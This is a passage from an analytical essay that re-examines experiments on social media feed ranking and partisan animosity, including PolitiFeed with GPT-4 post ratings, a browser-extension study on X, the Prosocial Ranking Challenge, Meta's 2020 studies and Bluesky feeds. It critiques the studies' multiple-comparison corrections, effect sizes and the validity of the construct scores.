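The results for downranking and chronological order differed by 0.17 degrees, with a standard error of 2.31 and a 95% confidence interval from about −4.7 to 4.4. The two feeds may not be equivalent, since the experiment could have missed a difference of three or four degrees in either direction. But there is no evidence here that using the score achieved anything that sorting by date didn't.

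If hostile posts make people colder, the downranked feed should have done better than the chronological one. The paper's description suggests that each feed showed the first 60 posts after sorting all 405. If so, since nearly four in five of the coders' ratings were the lowest possible, the downranked feed would have contained hardly any hostile posts. The chronological feed would have contained about the same proportion as the full collection.

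Chance could explain why it didn't. Or the posts that make readers colder may be both hostile and popular, so either way of sorting keeps most of them out of the top 60. Or popular posts may have some other quality, which the codebook doesn't measure, that has the same effect. The average construct score of the posts in each feed would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

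The remove-and-replace feed is better evidence for the score itself because it kept the engagement order. Its 4.48-degree advantage can't come from abandoning engagement ranking, though it could come from the friendlier posts it added.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge the tie with the chronological feed. They conclude that engagement ranking may pose the greatest risk, and that platforms could consider chronological order if they want a feed without ranking. They argue for the score because platforms are likely to want to keep curating, and the score lets them do so with less animosity. This is reasonable, and the remove-and-replace feed supports it, but it makes the score one of two remedies, and chronological order requires no scoring.

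Other evidence on engagement ranking is mixed. The Twitter survey by Milli and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found no significant effect on affective polarization when users spent seven weeks on one kind of feed or the other.

The ideologically balanced feed did only slightly better than the engagement feed. A perfectly balanced feed can still consist of insults from both sides, though balance is a common proposal for fixing feeds.

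### The missing correction

With 21 comparisons at the 5% level, about one false positive is expected on average even if all seven groups are the same. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives .05 / 21, or about .0024. Jia and colleagues write that they used this correction, but the published p-values for Study 1 don't seem to include it. For downranking, the difference of 4.97 is 2.36 times its standard error of 2.11. That corresponds to p = .02 before correction, which is the value the paper reports.

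After correction, neither the downranking result nor the remove-and-replace result is statistically significant. The only two significant differences, out of 21, are between no feed and the engagement feed and between no feed and the balanced feed, and the second is barely significant.

Correcting for 21 comparisons may be too strict, since most of those pairs were of no particular interest and the team had named six comparisons in advance. The threshold is .0083 for six comparisons and .0167 for only the three that compare a score-based feed with the engagement feed. Downranking's p-value, about .019, is slightly above even the looser threshold. The overall test across all seven groups was significant (p = .01), so the groups probably weren't all alike, but the large gap between no feed and the engagement feed may account for most of that result.

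Study 1 on its own is a promising but inconclusive result for downranking. If the true difference were exactly 4.97 degrees, an experiment of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of meeting the .0024 threshold. Raising that chance to four in five would have required about 580 people per group. The team had planned the sample size for the overall test, not for corrected comparisons between pairs.

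### The replication with GPT-4's scores

Study 2 compared GPT-4's ratings with the coders'. Study 3, run in June 2023, had 558 new participants and only three groups. One group read the engagement feed, another read the feed downranked using human ratings, and the third read a feed downranked using GPT-4's ratings.

| Feed | Average animosity | Difference from engagement feed | Corrected p | Effect size (d) |
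|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 74.82 | | | |
| Downranking, human ratings | 68.96 | −5.86 | .02 | −.27 |
| Downranking, GPT-4 ratings | 69.32 | −5.50 | .036 | −.25 |

The effect size d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so a d of −.25 means animosity was a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Downranking also had a d of −.25 in Study 1.

This time the published p-value seems to be corrected for multiple comparisons. If the three groups were about equal in size, a difference of 5.50 has a standard error of about 2.2 and an uncorrected p of about .012. Multiplying that p by three, for the three possible pairs of groups, gives almost exactly the published value.

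Study 3 is therefore stronger evidence on whether downranking beats engagement ranking. The team stated the prediction beforehand, tested it on new people, and made few enough comparisons for the result to remain significant after correction. Roughly pooling the two estimates for the human-rated feed gives 5.4 degrees, with a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 8.4 and a p-value of about .0005, which would meet even the strict threshold from Study 1. This slightly overstates the feed's effect, because the team chose downranking for the follow-up after it had the best result of the three score-based feeds in Study 1.

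GPT-4's mistakes on individual variables don't appear to have mattered much here, since the two downranked feeds were 0.36 degrees apart. But about half of the 405 posts had also been used to refine GPT-4's prompts, so its ratings may have been a little closer to the coders' than they would be on new posts.

The two differences in Study 3 are not fully independent because both are comparisons with the same engagement group. If that group contained unusually partisan people, both feeds would have looked more effective than they were. The posts were the same as in Study 1, so the result applies to one collection from January 2023. Because Study 3 had no chronological group, it couldn't show whether ranking by GPT-4's scores does better than sorting by date.

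Animosity was about four degrees lower in June than in March for both the engagement feed and the human-rated downranked feed. Jia and colleagues suspect this was because the posts were out of date by June. The drop was nearly as large as the effect of changing the ranking, so comparing groups across the two experiments would be misleading.

### Did readers mind?

On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction was 4.53 for the engagement feed, 4.80 for downranking and 5.20 for remove-and-replace. Democrats were more satisfied with both score-based feeds than with the engagement feed. Republicans were more satisfied only with remove-and-replace, and rated downranking about the same as engagement. These p-values also look uncorrected, but a platform would be concerned about a fall in satisfaction, and the data are consistent with a drop of at most about a tenth of a point with downranking.

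The evidence on time spent is weaker. In Study 1, people spent an average of 489 seconds on the downranked feed and 400 on the engagement feed (p = .30). Times on the downranked feed varied widely, probably because a few people left the page open, so the true difference could be anything from a loss of more than a minute to a gain of about four minutes. Study 3 was more precise. Its averages ranged from 310 to 326 seconds, though the data for GPT-4's feed are still compatible with a loss of up to about 45 seconds.

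The study asked participants to read 60 posts. They weren't choosing between PolitiFeed and a video app, and they had no reason to come back the next day. Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024) suggests that users will keep clicking if companies adopt such feeds. The experiments measured engagement as time on the page, which is weak evidence for that prediction.

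### Warnings and free speech

Readers of the content-warning feed were much more likely to see a threat to free speech than readers of any other feed. The differences ranged from .57 to .77 standard deviations, or roughly one point on a seven-point scale. All had p-values below .001 and would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. Downranking and remove-and-replace did not raise this concern.

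Only one of the four survey questions behind this result mentions freedom of expression. The others ask whether the platform tried to manipulate users, pressure them or make a decision for them. The scale is therefore closer to a measure of feeling manipulated or pressured than of freedom of expression, and it isn't surprising that a blurred post with a label makes people feel that way.

Readers of the downranked feed had nothing similar to react to, because moving a post down leaves no visible gap. Their ratings may have been low only because they didn't notice the change. On a real platform they would eventually find out, from a company announcement or from people whose posts had lost readers. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* asked people directly about removing false headlines, and estimated a .65 probability that a Republican would regard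 removal as censorship, against .29 for a Democrat. An experiment that told readers how their feed had been ranked would be a fairer test of whether they accept the ranking.

The evidence is weak for Jia and colleagues' further claim that the warnings backfired among conservatives. Republicans who saw the warnings averaged 74.70 on animosity, compared with 72.44 for Republicans in the engagement group, while Democrats who saw them averaged 6.71 lower than Democrats in the engagement group. The published averages imply that each of these two groups had only about 70 to 85 Republicans, which puts the standard error of the Republican difference at around 3 degrees, so a rise of 2.26 could easily be due to chance. The test for whether the feeds affected the two parties differently wasn't significant either (p = .40).

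It isn't clear that the warnings were less effective than downranking at reducing animosity, because the two feeds differed by only 1.95 degrees (p = .37). The team suggests that the perceived threat to free speech made the warnings less effective, which may be true.

### Undemocratic practices, and who moved

The survey also asked about support for four undemocratic practices: closing polling stations in the other side's areas, ignoring unfavourable court rulings, prosecuting journalists, and rejecting lost elections. None of the feeds detectably changed this support (p = .47 across the seven groups). Average support was already low, at 15.62 out of 100, and Jia and colleagues note that earlier research found it harder to shift than animosity. A feed that reduces animosity may therefore not reduce support for undemocratic practices.

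In a further analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers split participants into weak and strong partisans. The table gives the effect sizes relative to the engagement feed.

| Feed | Weak partisans | Strong partisans |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, remove-and-replace | −.42 | −.14 |
| Study 1, downranking | −.29 | −.22 |
| Study 3, downranking, human ratings | −.44 | −.18 |
| Study 3, downranking, GPT-4 ratings | −.26 | −.14 |

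The team concludes that the effect comes from weak partisans and not from strong ones, but it seems safer to say that strong partisans probably moved less. The pattern points the same way in every row, and in Study 1 the test for a difference between weak and strong partisans was significant (p = .03). However, the two groups' results for downranking in Study 1 are nearly the same (−.29 and −.22), and the fact that only one has a p-value below .05 is a poor reason to say that only one group was affected. For GPT-4's feed in Study 3, even the weak partisans' result had a p-value of .08.

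If that is right, it limits what such a feed can do, because the feed would least affect the people most hostile to the other party.

### Seven minutes of nothing but politics

Every post in PolitiFeed was political, whereas politics made up about 6% of posts on Twitter and 2% on Facebook, according to earlier estimates that Jia and colleagues cite. They accept that the effect on a real feed may be subtler. They also use PolitiFeed's high share of political posts to explain why they found an effect when Meta's experiments during the 2020 election did not.

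The team also suggests that timing may explain the result, since participants rated the other party minutes after reading and immediate reactions may be easier to change than long-held attitudes. They argue that a short-term shift is still useful because it could help people talk civilly online while they continue to disagree. This is possible, but the experiments did not test it because participants didn't talk to anyone.

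The effect may not last, since research on other ways to reduce animosity has found that their effects fade. *Why Depolarization is Hard (2025)* combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 studies and found an average shift of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, almost the same as for the downranked feed. The shift decayed within two weeks. Giving people several treatments at once, or repeating them as boosters, didn't make the reductions substantially larger or longer-lasting. A larger effect also faded in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, in which supporters of opposite parties talked about their idea of a perfect day. Animosity immediately dropped enough to reverse about two decades of increases, but the drop was gone within three months.

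People use a feed every day, unlike these treatments, so the effect might not need to last if the next session renews it. A single-session experiment can't show whether that happens or whether readers get used to the calmer feed.

*Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* reports that, in an earlier study, a brewery's commercial of under four and a half minutes, in which strangers with opposed views build a bar counter together, reduced partisan animosity by .53 standard deviations. That is about twice the effect of downranking, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the downranked feed's quarter of a standard deviation is relative to a feed that seems to have made people colder.

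Another limitation, Jia and colleagues point out, is that the participant pool isn't nationally representative and its members may be more comfortable with digital media than most Americans. Paid participants might also guess what researchers hope to find. That was somewhat harder here because each person saw only one feed and had nothing to compare it with, though the warnings may have given the purpose away.

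The posts also came from politicians, parties and government pages that the participants had not chosen to follow. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* avoided ready-made feeds because people may miss the subtext of posts from outside their usual reading. A joke from a familiar account and an attack from an unknown senator may affect a reader differently, even if they have the same construct score. Jia and colleagues called for long experiments on people's own feeds, and by April 2024 the team was working on one, according to Stanford HAI.

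## Experiments on people's own feeds

In summer 2024, Piccardi and colleagues ran a field experiment on X, paying 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans to read the site in a desktop browser for ten days. The first three days were a baseline, and the treatment groups saw altered feeds for the other seven. Participants read posts from accounts they followed or that X had picked for them, with politics mixed in with other topics, so the study avoided the most artificial features of PolitiFeed.

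### Ten days on X

The team ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. The reduced-exposure experiment pushed nearly all AAPA posts (those expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity) out of view, and the increased-exposure experiment inserted extra ones.

The table compares each treatment group with its control group. Warmth, anger and sadness are on scales from 0 to 100, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

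| | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| AAPA posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
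| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |
| Minutes a day on X, treatment against control | 42.2 against 46.8 | 41.3 against 44.4 |

These figures come from the preprint. Northeastern University, where co-author Chenyan Jia works, summarises the published results as two degrees warmer and two degrees cooler, which is consistent with the preprint's figures.

In the survey afterwards, the two results are each barely significant (p = .035 and .036). But the two experiments used different people, and both effects went in the predicted direction. Combining the p-values by a standard method gives about .003, so chance is unlikely to explain both results. The main estimates leave out 166 people who didn't answer the relevant questions inside the feed. Including them shrinks the effects slightly, to 1.87 and −2.24 degrees, but both are still significant.

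The two effects are about the same size, even though the changes in exposure were very different. During the baseline, AAPA posts made up 10.6% of what people saw, or roughly 17 of their 158 posts a day. A 91.2% cut removes about 15 of those, while a 23.1% increase adds only about four. Per post, adding hostile content seems to have had around four times the effect of removing it. The added posts came from the 100 with the highest scores, so they may have been more hostile than the removed ones. People may also notice an unusually nasty post more than they notice its absence. But both confidence intervals are wide enough that the effect per post could have been the same.

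The in-feed questions capture more immediate reactions than the final survey. In the reduced-exposure experiment, the software placed the question directly after an AAPA post in the control group's feed. The treatment group saw the question in the same position, but without the hostile post above it. Part of the 3.24-degree difference may therefore be the control group's reaction to the post they had just read. Similarly, anger and sadness changed in the feed but not significantly in the survey afterwards. The day-after figures are therefore a better guide to people's attitudes, although nobody measured whether the change lasted beyond that day.

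Participants don't seem to have worked out what the extension was doing. When the researchers asked whether it had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said they had noticed nothing, with similar shares in every group. A statistical model using the written answers did no better than chance at predicting whether someone was in a treatment or control group. Participants are therefore unlikely to have given warmer or colder ratings to please the researchers.

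The reduced-exposure group spent about 10% less time on X than its control group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .10). The increased-exposure group also spent 7% less time than its controls, so both differences look more like noise than a response to hostile posts. Still, a company that makes its money from attention would want a much larger trial before ruling out a 10% loss.

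The sample also favours finding an effect. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. A feed with little political content has few AAPA posts, so reducing them would change it little.

### The other seven attitudes

Piccardi and colleagues used eight attitudes to select the posts and surveyed participants on all of them. Only partisan animosity changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Before correction, reduced exposure appeared to lower biased evaluation of politicised facts, and increased exposure appeared to raise opposition to bipartisanship. If these effects were real, each would probably appear at least weakly in both experiments, but each was notable in only one.

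The team chose the sample size to detect changes on the thermometer, so small effects on support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence remain possible. Still, in both the field experiment and PolitiFeed, changing the feed shifted feelings about the other party without detectably shifting support for undemocratic practices.

In an exploratory analysis that controlled for people's initial feelings, posts expressing three of the eight attitudes were associated with colder feelings at the end of the study: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of facts. Posts expressing support for partisan violence, undemocratic practices or undemocratic candidates showed no such link. These are only correlations, and posts that support violence may be too rare for the analysis to detect their effect. But the pattern suggests that ordinary hostility and one-sidedness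 accounted for most of the effect, and that a simpler score might have worked nearly as well as one based on all eight questions.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports a larger and longer experiment that changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The organisers held a competition for ranking algorithms that might benefit society, chose three entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to a control group.

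| Algorithm | How it scored posts | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Average of six classifier scores: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity | Reordered posts and comments |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same average, minus penalties for nine traits, including insults, threats, moral outrage and fearmongering | Reordered posts and comments |
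| Challenging Stereotypes | GPT-4o's judgement of how far a post departs from political type, or how badly it fits the reader's view of its source | Replaced the most political 20% of posts |
| Diverse Approval | The lower of two predicted ratings, one for the average Democrat and one for the average Republican | Replaced political posts, and added more if they made up under 15% of the feed |
| Add News | Similarity in topic to posts the user had recently been served, with 95 reliable news outlets as the only sources | Added news, up to 15% of the user's daily posts |

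A good post for Challenging Stereotypes might report that Texas produces more solar power than California. Add News gave half its weight to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones.

None of the five used the anti-democratic attitudes codebook. The closest is Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, because insults and moral outrage overlap with the codebook's "name-calling" and "emotion or exaggeration". The experiment therefore tests the broader idea of designing a feed for a social outcome, and provides little evidence about whether that codebook is good.

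Its main measure of affective polarization was an index of two gaps, one between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party, and one between how comfortable they were having friends from each. Across all five algorithms, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (standard error 0.012, 95% confidence interval about 0.003 to 0.051). The thermometer gap narrowed by 1.48 degrees, from an average of about 40, but this change wasn't significant on its own (p = .06).

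In the next table, negative numbers are good in the polarization column and bad in the experience column. Both columns are in standard deviations. An asterisk marks p < .05.

| Algorithm | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
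| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Pooled, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Only two algorithms reduced polarization significantly by themselves. The results for the two bridging algorithms, 0.042 and 0.015, are too close in this experiment to conclude that penalising toxic posts made a difference. Add News did just as well without removing any hostile posts.

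All five estimates are in the intended direction, which the team takes as a sign that many kinds of algorithm might work. This is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five algorithms were compared with the same control group. If that group happened to become slightly more polarized for other reasons, every algorithm would look more effective than it was.

The p-values also appear to be uncorrected for multiple comparisons. The team preregistered ten primary outcomes, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to .005. The fall in reported experience (p ≈ .002) would meet that threshold, but the pooled polarization result (p ≈ .02) would not. The evidence that these feeds made people's experience slightly worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization, even if one argues that polarization deserves a looser threshold because four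 of the five algorithms were designed to reduce it.

Support for partisan violence did not fall. It rose by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.015 to 0.055, so a worthwhile reduction is unlikely. Well-being, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news didn't change significantly either. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Distrust of people in general is one of the eight variables in the codebook, so this is some evidence of change beyond partisan animosity.

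### Time and enjoyment

The paper's best-known result is probably that people spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X. That would mean X could have less polarized users and more engagement at the same time. People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit.

These pooled figures for all five algorithms are problematic because, on every platform, they match the supplement's separate results for the two bridging algorithms combined almost to the last digit. An ordinary average could not produce this match, because Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute. A plain average of the five gives an increase of about 0.13 minutes on X, and decreases of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

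The likely cause is the statistical model, which compares people on the same date who are the same number of days into their treatment. For most of the control group, the count of days started in September, as it did for the bridging algorithms. The other three algorithms started in October, so most of the people using them would have had no matching controls and contributed almost nothing to the estimate. If so, the headline increase on X applies to the two bridging algorithms. The polarization result doesn't have this problem, since the survey analysis used a simpler model and its pooled figure is close to the average of the five algorithms.

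The changes were fractions of a minute a day, but participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X and under six on Facebook. For the two bridging algorithms, the changes amount to roughly 11% more time on X, 7% less on Facebook and 11% less on Reddit. A 7% loss would certainly matter to Facebook. The team doesn't know why X differed, but X's own ranking may have been less effective at keeping people on the site.

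The measure of experience combined four questions, such as whether people had recently learned something useful on the platform or seen something "bad for the world". Most of the drop came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The paper suggests that both may have replaced posts people valued. This may be true of Challenging Stereotypes, but according to the supplement, Add News removed nothing. Perhaps people don't enjoy extra news during an election. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic has the best overall record. It reduced polarization without clearly reducing enjoyment, and people spent less time on only two of the three platforms.

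### Degrees and years

Both teams express their results as years of rising polarization in the United States. Piccardi and colleagues equate their two effects with 3 and 3.6 years, which implies a trend of about 0.7 degrees a year. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* uses 0.6 degrees a year and gets about two and a half years.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes the effects sound larger than they are, because the trend is so slow that almost any detectable shift equals years of change. The conversion also multiplies the uncertainty. At 0.7 degrees a year, the interval around Piccardi and colleagues' reduced-exposure result runs from less than three months to nearly six years, and the interval around the Challenge's thermometer result runs from just below zero to five years.

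The conversion also equates two kinds of change. A national trend over four decades reflects lasting changes in millions of people, and presumably in parties, news media and where people live. A survey taken the day after a week on a modified feed could be measuring an effect that disappears within days.

The two conversions use different measures. Piccardi and colleagues report warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge reports the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one, which can also shrink if people cool towards their own side. Participants in the Challenge warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own by about equal amounts, though neither change was significant alone. If the thermometer ratings followed the same split, people warmed to the other party by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect on X. The Challenge paper therefore overstates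 the similarity when it describes its 1.5 degrees as similar to the earlier 2.1.

The size of the effect is easier to grasp if we compare two people picked at random, one from the treatment group and one from the control group. If the treatment had no effect, the treated person would be the warmer of the two half the time. With a shift of 2.11 degrees and the spread of answers that Jia and colleagues found, the treated person would be warmer about 53% of the time. In the Challenge, the treated person would have the smaller gap about 51% of the time.

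Small average effects can still matter if they reach a whole country and last. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users would share less polarizing material. And politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently if hostile posts no longer reached a large audience.

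The point about phones is the most convincing, because participants saw altered feeds for only about nine minutes a day, while people in Piccardi and colleagues' study had X open for an average of 44. The other two reasons are plausible but untested. Incentives could also work against the algorithm, because once politicians knew that a classifier rewarded personal stories and compassion, some would learn to include both in their attacks.

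The experiment doesn't show that the effects of an algorithmic change are "permanent, and potentially compounding", as the same article claims. People answered the last survey in January 2025, three to four and a half months after most of them had started, and the altered feeds were still running. The published estimate also combines that survey with one from just before the election, so it can't show whether the effect was growing or fading. The result does suggest that some effect can persist while the treatment continues, which a single session on PolitiFeed couldn't show.

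### Meta's experiments in 2020

Before these studies, the largest field experiments on whether feeds affect polarization had found no effect. Academics and Meta researchers ran those earlier experiments together on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 presidential election, under an agreement that Meta couldn't block any results.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo-chamber theory on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook downranked everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Content from these sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw, and they saw less uncivil language. There was no detectable change in any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization.

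*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that switching users to a chronological feed considerably reduced the time they spent on both platforms. A third experiment removed reshared posts. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess, who worked on the project.

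The newer results conflict less with the Facebook experiment than they seem to, because that experiment could have missed effects as small as theirs. Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is about 2.6 degrees on a thermometer like the one Jia and colleagues used. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of 2.11 degrees, and the Challenge's effect was smaller.

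There may also be a real difference, and several explanations are possible.

Cutting like-minded sources by a third for three months may have removed very few hostile posts, even though the treatment was long and the change to the feed was big. Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. If a third of it was AAPA, as on X, and a little over half came from like-minded sources, the cut would have removed AAPA posts making up about 0.4% of the feed, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly 10%. The share of hostile posts on Facebook is a guess, but the difference is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the guess were far off.

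**Targeting by content** is closely related to dose and is the explanation the Challenge team prefers. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, whereas Meta's experiments changed who posts came from, how they spread or what order they appeared in, and any effect on hostility was a by-product. The chronological feed showed people less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and these effects might cancel out.

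**Platform.** In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, a chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization on X either. This suggests that the kind of change matters more than the platform, although X may be more hostile than Facebook. In the Challenge, polarization fell by a non-significant 0.015 standard deviations among participants who didn't use X at all. But adding back people who used X for less than five minutes a week returns the estimate to 0.027, and it would be strange if such light use accounted for most of the effect.

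Meta's experiments, Piccardi and colleagues' study and the Challenge all took place around presidential elections, so a heated campaign can't explain why only some found an effect. But the 2020 and 2024 campaigns differed in many ways, and no experiment used the same algorithm in both.

Targeting by content is the explanation that best fits this pattern, but it isn't proven, because nobody has compared a chronological feed with one that demotes AAPA posts among the same group of real users. The two feeds tied when compared in PolitiFeed.

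None of these experiments measures how people who write posts would respond if a platform changed its algorithm for everybody. Milli and colleagues point this out about Meta's test of the chronological feed, and the same limitation applies to the browser extensions. Both the null and the positive results could therefore understate the effect of a permanent change.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can control the whole ranking algorithm. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used this to compare three feeds over eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how 2,000 Democrats and Republicans read a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed the team called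 "diversified extremity". This third feed reduced the reach of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Brady's business school, reports that after the election the engagement feed showed people nearly 80% more moral outrage and 57.3% more political posts than the chronological feed. This supports Milli and colleagues' finding that engagement ranking selects angrier material, using an algorithm whose workings the researchers knew completely.

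The engagement feed also increased perceived partisan animosity. Unlike the thermometer, this measures how much people think others in their network dislike the other party, which can rise without people becoming angrier themselves. A third-party summary of the underlying paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, reports an increase of about 4.5 points after the election. According to the summary, the diversified feed did not significantly change animosity, and the study detected no change in how extreme people's own views on political issues were.

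The two university accounts differ on another result. The team asked people how acceptable others in their network found toxic posts, and the engagement feed made their guesses less accurate. Kellogg Insight says these users thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was, but Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying the opposite, that they underestimated how inappropriate others found it. Kellogg Insight's version is probably right, because both accounts call the result surprising, and the researchers had expected a toxic feed to make toxicity seem normal. Brady suggests that users misjudged their network because toxic posts often attract angry replies, which make the network look disapproving.

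Kellogg Insight also presents the diversified feed as neutral about content, quoting Brady as saying that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only limited the influence of extreme users. But Northwestern University's description includes making toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely, and both require judging what a post says. The experiment therefore can't show that limiting the influence of the most active accounts would be enough without scoring content.

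After the election, users of the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed. Their posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. According to the third-party summary, only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic posts, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. An algorithm that learns from everyone's clicks can therefore end up serving the tastes of a small minority.

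Bluesky's users lean left and chose a network that advertises control over one's feed, so they may be unusually receptive to a calmer feed. Members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommendation system for Bluesky and related apps. It would let people choose such feeds on their phones as well, which the browser extensions could not do.

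## Whether a lower score means less harm to democracy

If feeds like these reached millions of people and the average construct score of what they read fell, democracy would be safer only if four things were true. Lower scores would have to mean less exposure to harmful posts, less exposure would have to change readers' attitudes, changed attitudes would have to change what people do as citizens, and that behaviour would have to affect elections, courts and legislatures.

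| Link | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Score to exposure | A ranking rule cut AAPA posts in real feeds by 91.2% |
| Exposure to attitude | Randomised experiments moved feelings towards the other party by about two degrees, with no detectable fall in support for undemocratic practices or violence |
| Attitude to behaviour | Survey experiments measured what people say they would support or do, with conflicting results |
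| Behaviour to institutions | No feed experiment has tested this, and one of ordinary size couldn't |

The last link is the hardest to study. Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, compare two presidential elections. In 2000, Al Gore lost Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, and conceded after the Supreme Court stopped the recount. In 2020, Donald Trump lost by 74 electoral votes, and he and his legal team filed more than 60 lawsuits. Voters' dislike of the other party grew a great deal between the two elections, but the review finds scant evidence that this dislike directly contributes to democratic backsliding, the decay of democratic institutions and accountability. Backsliding mostly comes from people in office who use legal-looking means to escape accountability.

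Voters' attitudes could still matter, though, because voters put those people in office. So it is important to know which attitudes the score measures.

### What the score measures

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. Psychologists have worried about it for decades, and Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought it into computing in their 2021 paper *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that many harms from algorithms come from a mismatch between a concept and its measurement. For example, courts want to know a defendant's risk of committing another crime, but the data record arrests.

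*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach et al., 2025) distinguishes between a broad concept, its explicit definition, the instrument used to measure it, and the numbers the instrument produces. Here the concept is harm to democracy, the definition is the list of eight attitudes, the instrument is a codebook or a set of prompts, and the numbers are the construct scores.

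Jia and colleagues moved from measuring people to rating posts for their likely effect on an audience. This changed the definition of what is measured as well as the instrument, so evidence that the original survey works doesn't automatically apply to the prompts.

Some of that evidence is good. Voelkel and colleagues gave each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. Untreated participants gave away 17.6 cents on average. Across the 25 treatments, effects on thermometer ratings correlated at 0.83 with effects on these gifts. Such agreement between different measures of the same concept is called convergent validity. It shows that thermometer ratings reflect something people will act on, at least for small sums.

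For posts, the only comparable evidence is the language model's agreement with human coders, who used the same codebook. A more independent check would compare construct scores with readers' own reports, such as those in Milli and colleagues' tweet-by-tweet survey. If high-scoring tweets were the ones that made readers feel worse about the other side, the score would have much stronger support.

A measure has content validity if it covers all of its concept and nothing else. All eight variables describe the attitudes of ordinary citizens, but a post that gives the wrong date for an election could keep thousands of people from voting without expressing any of these attitudes. Under the original codebook, irrelevant content such as a cheerful exclamation about a bridge also adds to the score.

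People also disagree about what the concept should cover. Kokkonen and Harteveld (2025), in *Affective polarization, democratic norms, and support for elite transgression*, point out that someone may want to restrict a party's rights because they sincerely believe the party would end democracy. A post calling for a ban on such a party could be anti-democratic or a defence of democracy, depending on whether its author is right about the threat. But people who dislike a party tend to overestimate the threat it poses, and a rater that sees only the post can't determine whether the threat is real.

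A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts the outcomes it should. The score does this reasonably well for feelings towards the other party, since reducing or increasing exposure to high-scoring posts moved those feelings in the expected direction. But in their exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found no such link for posts expressing the three strictly antidemocratic attitudes.

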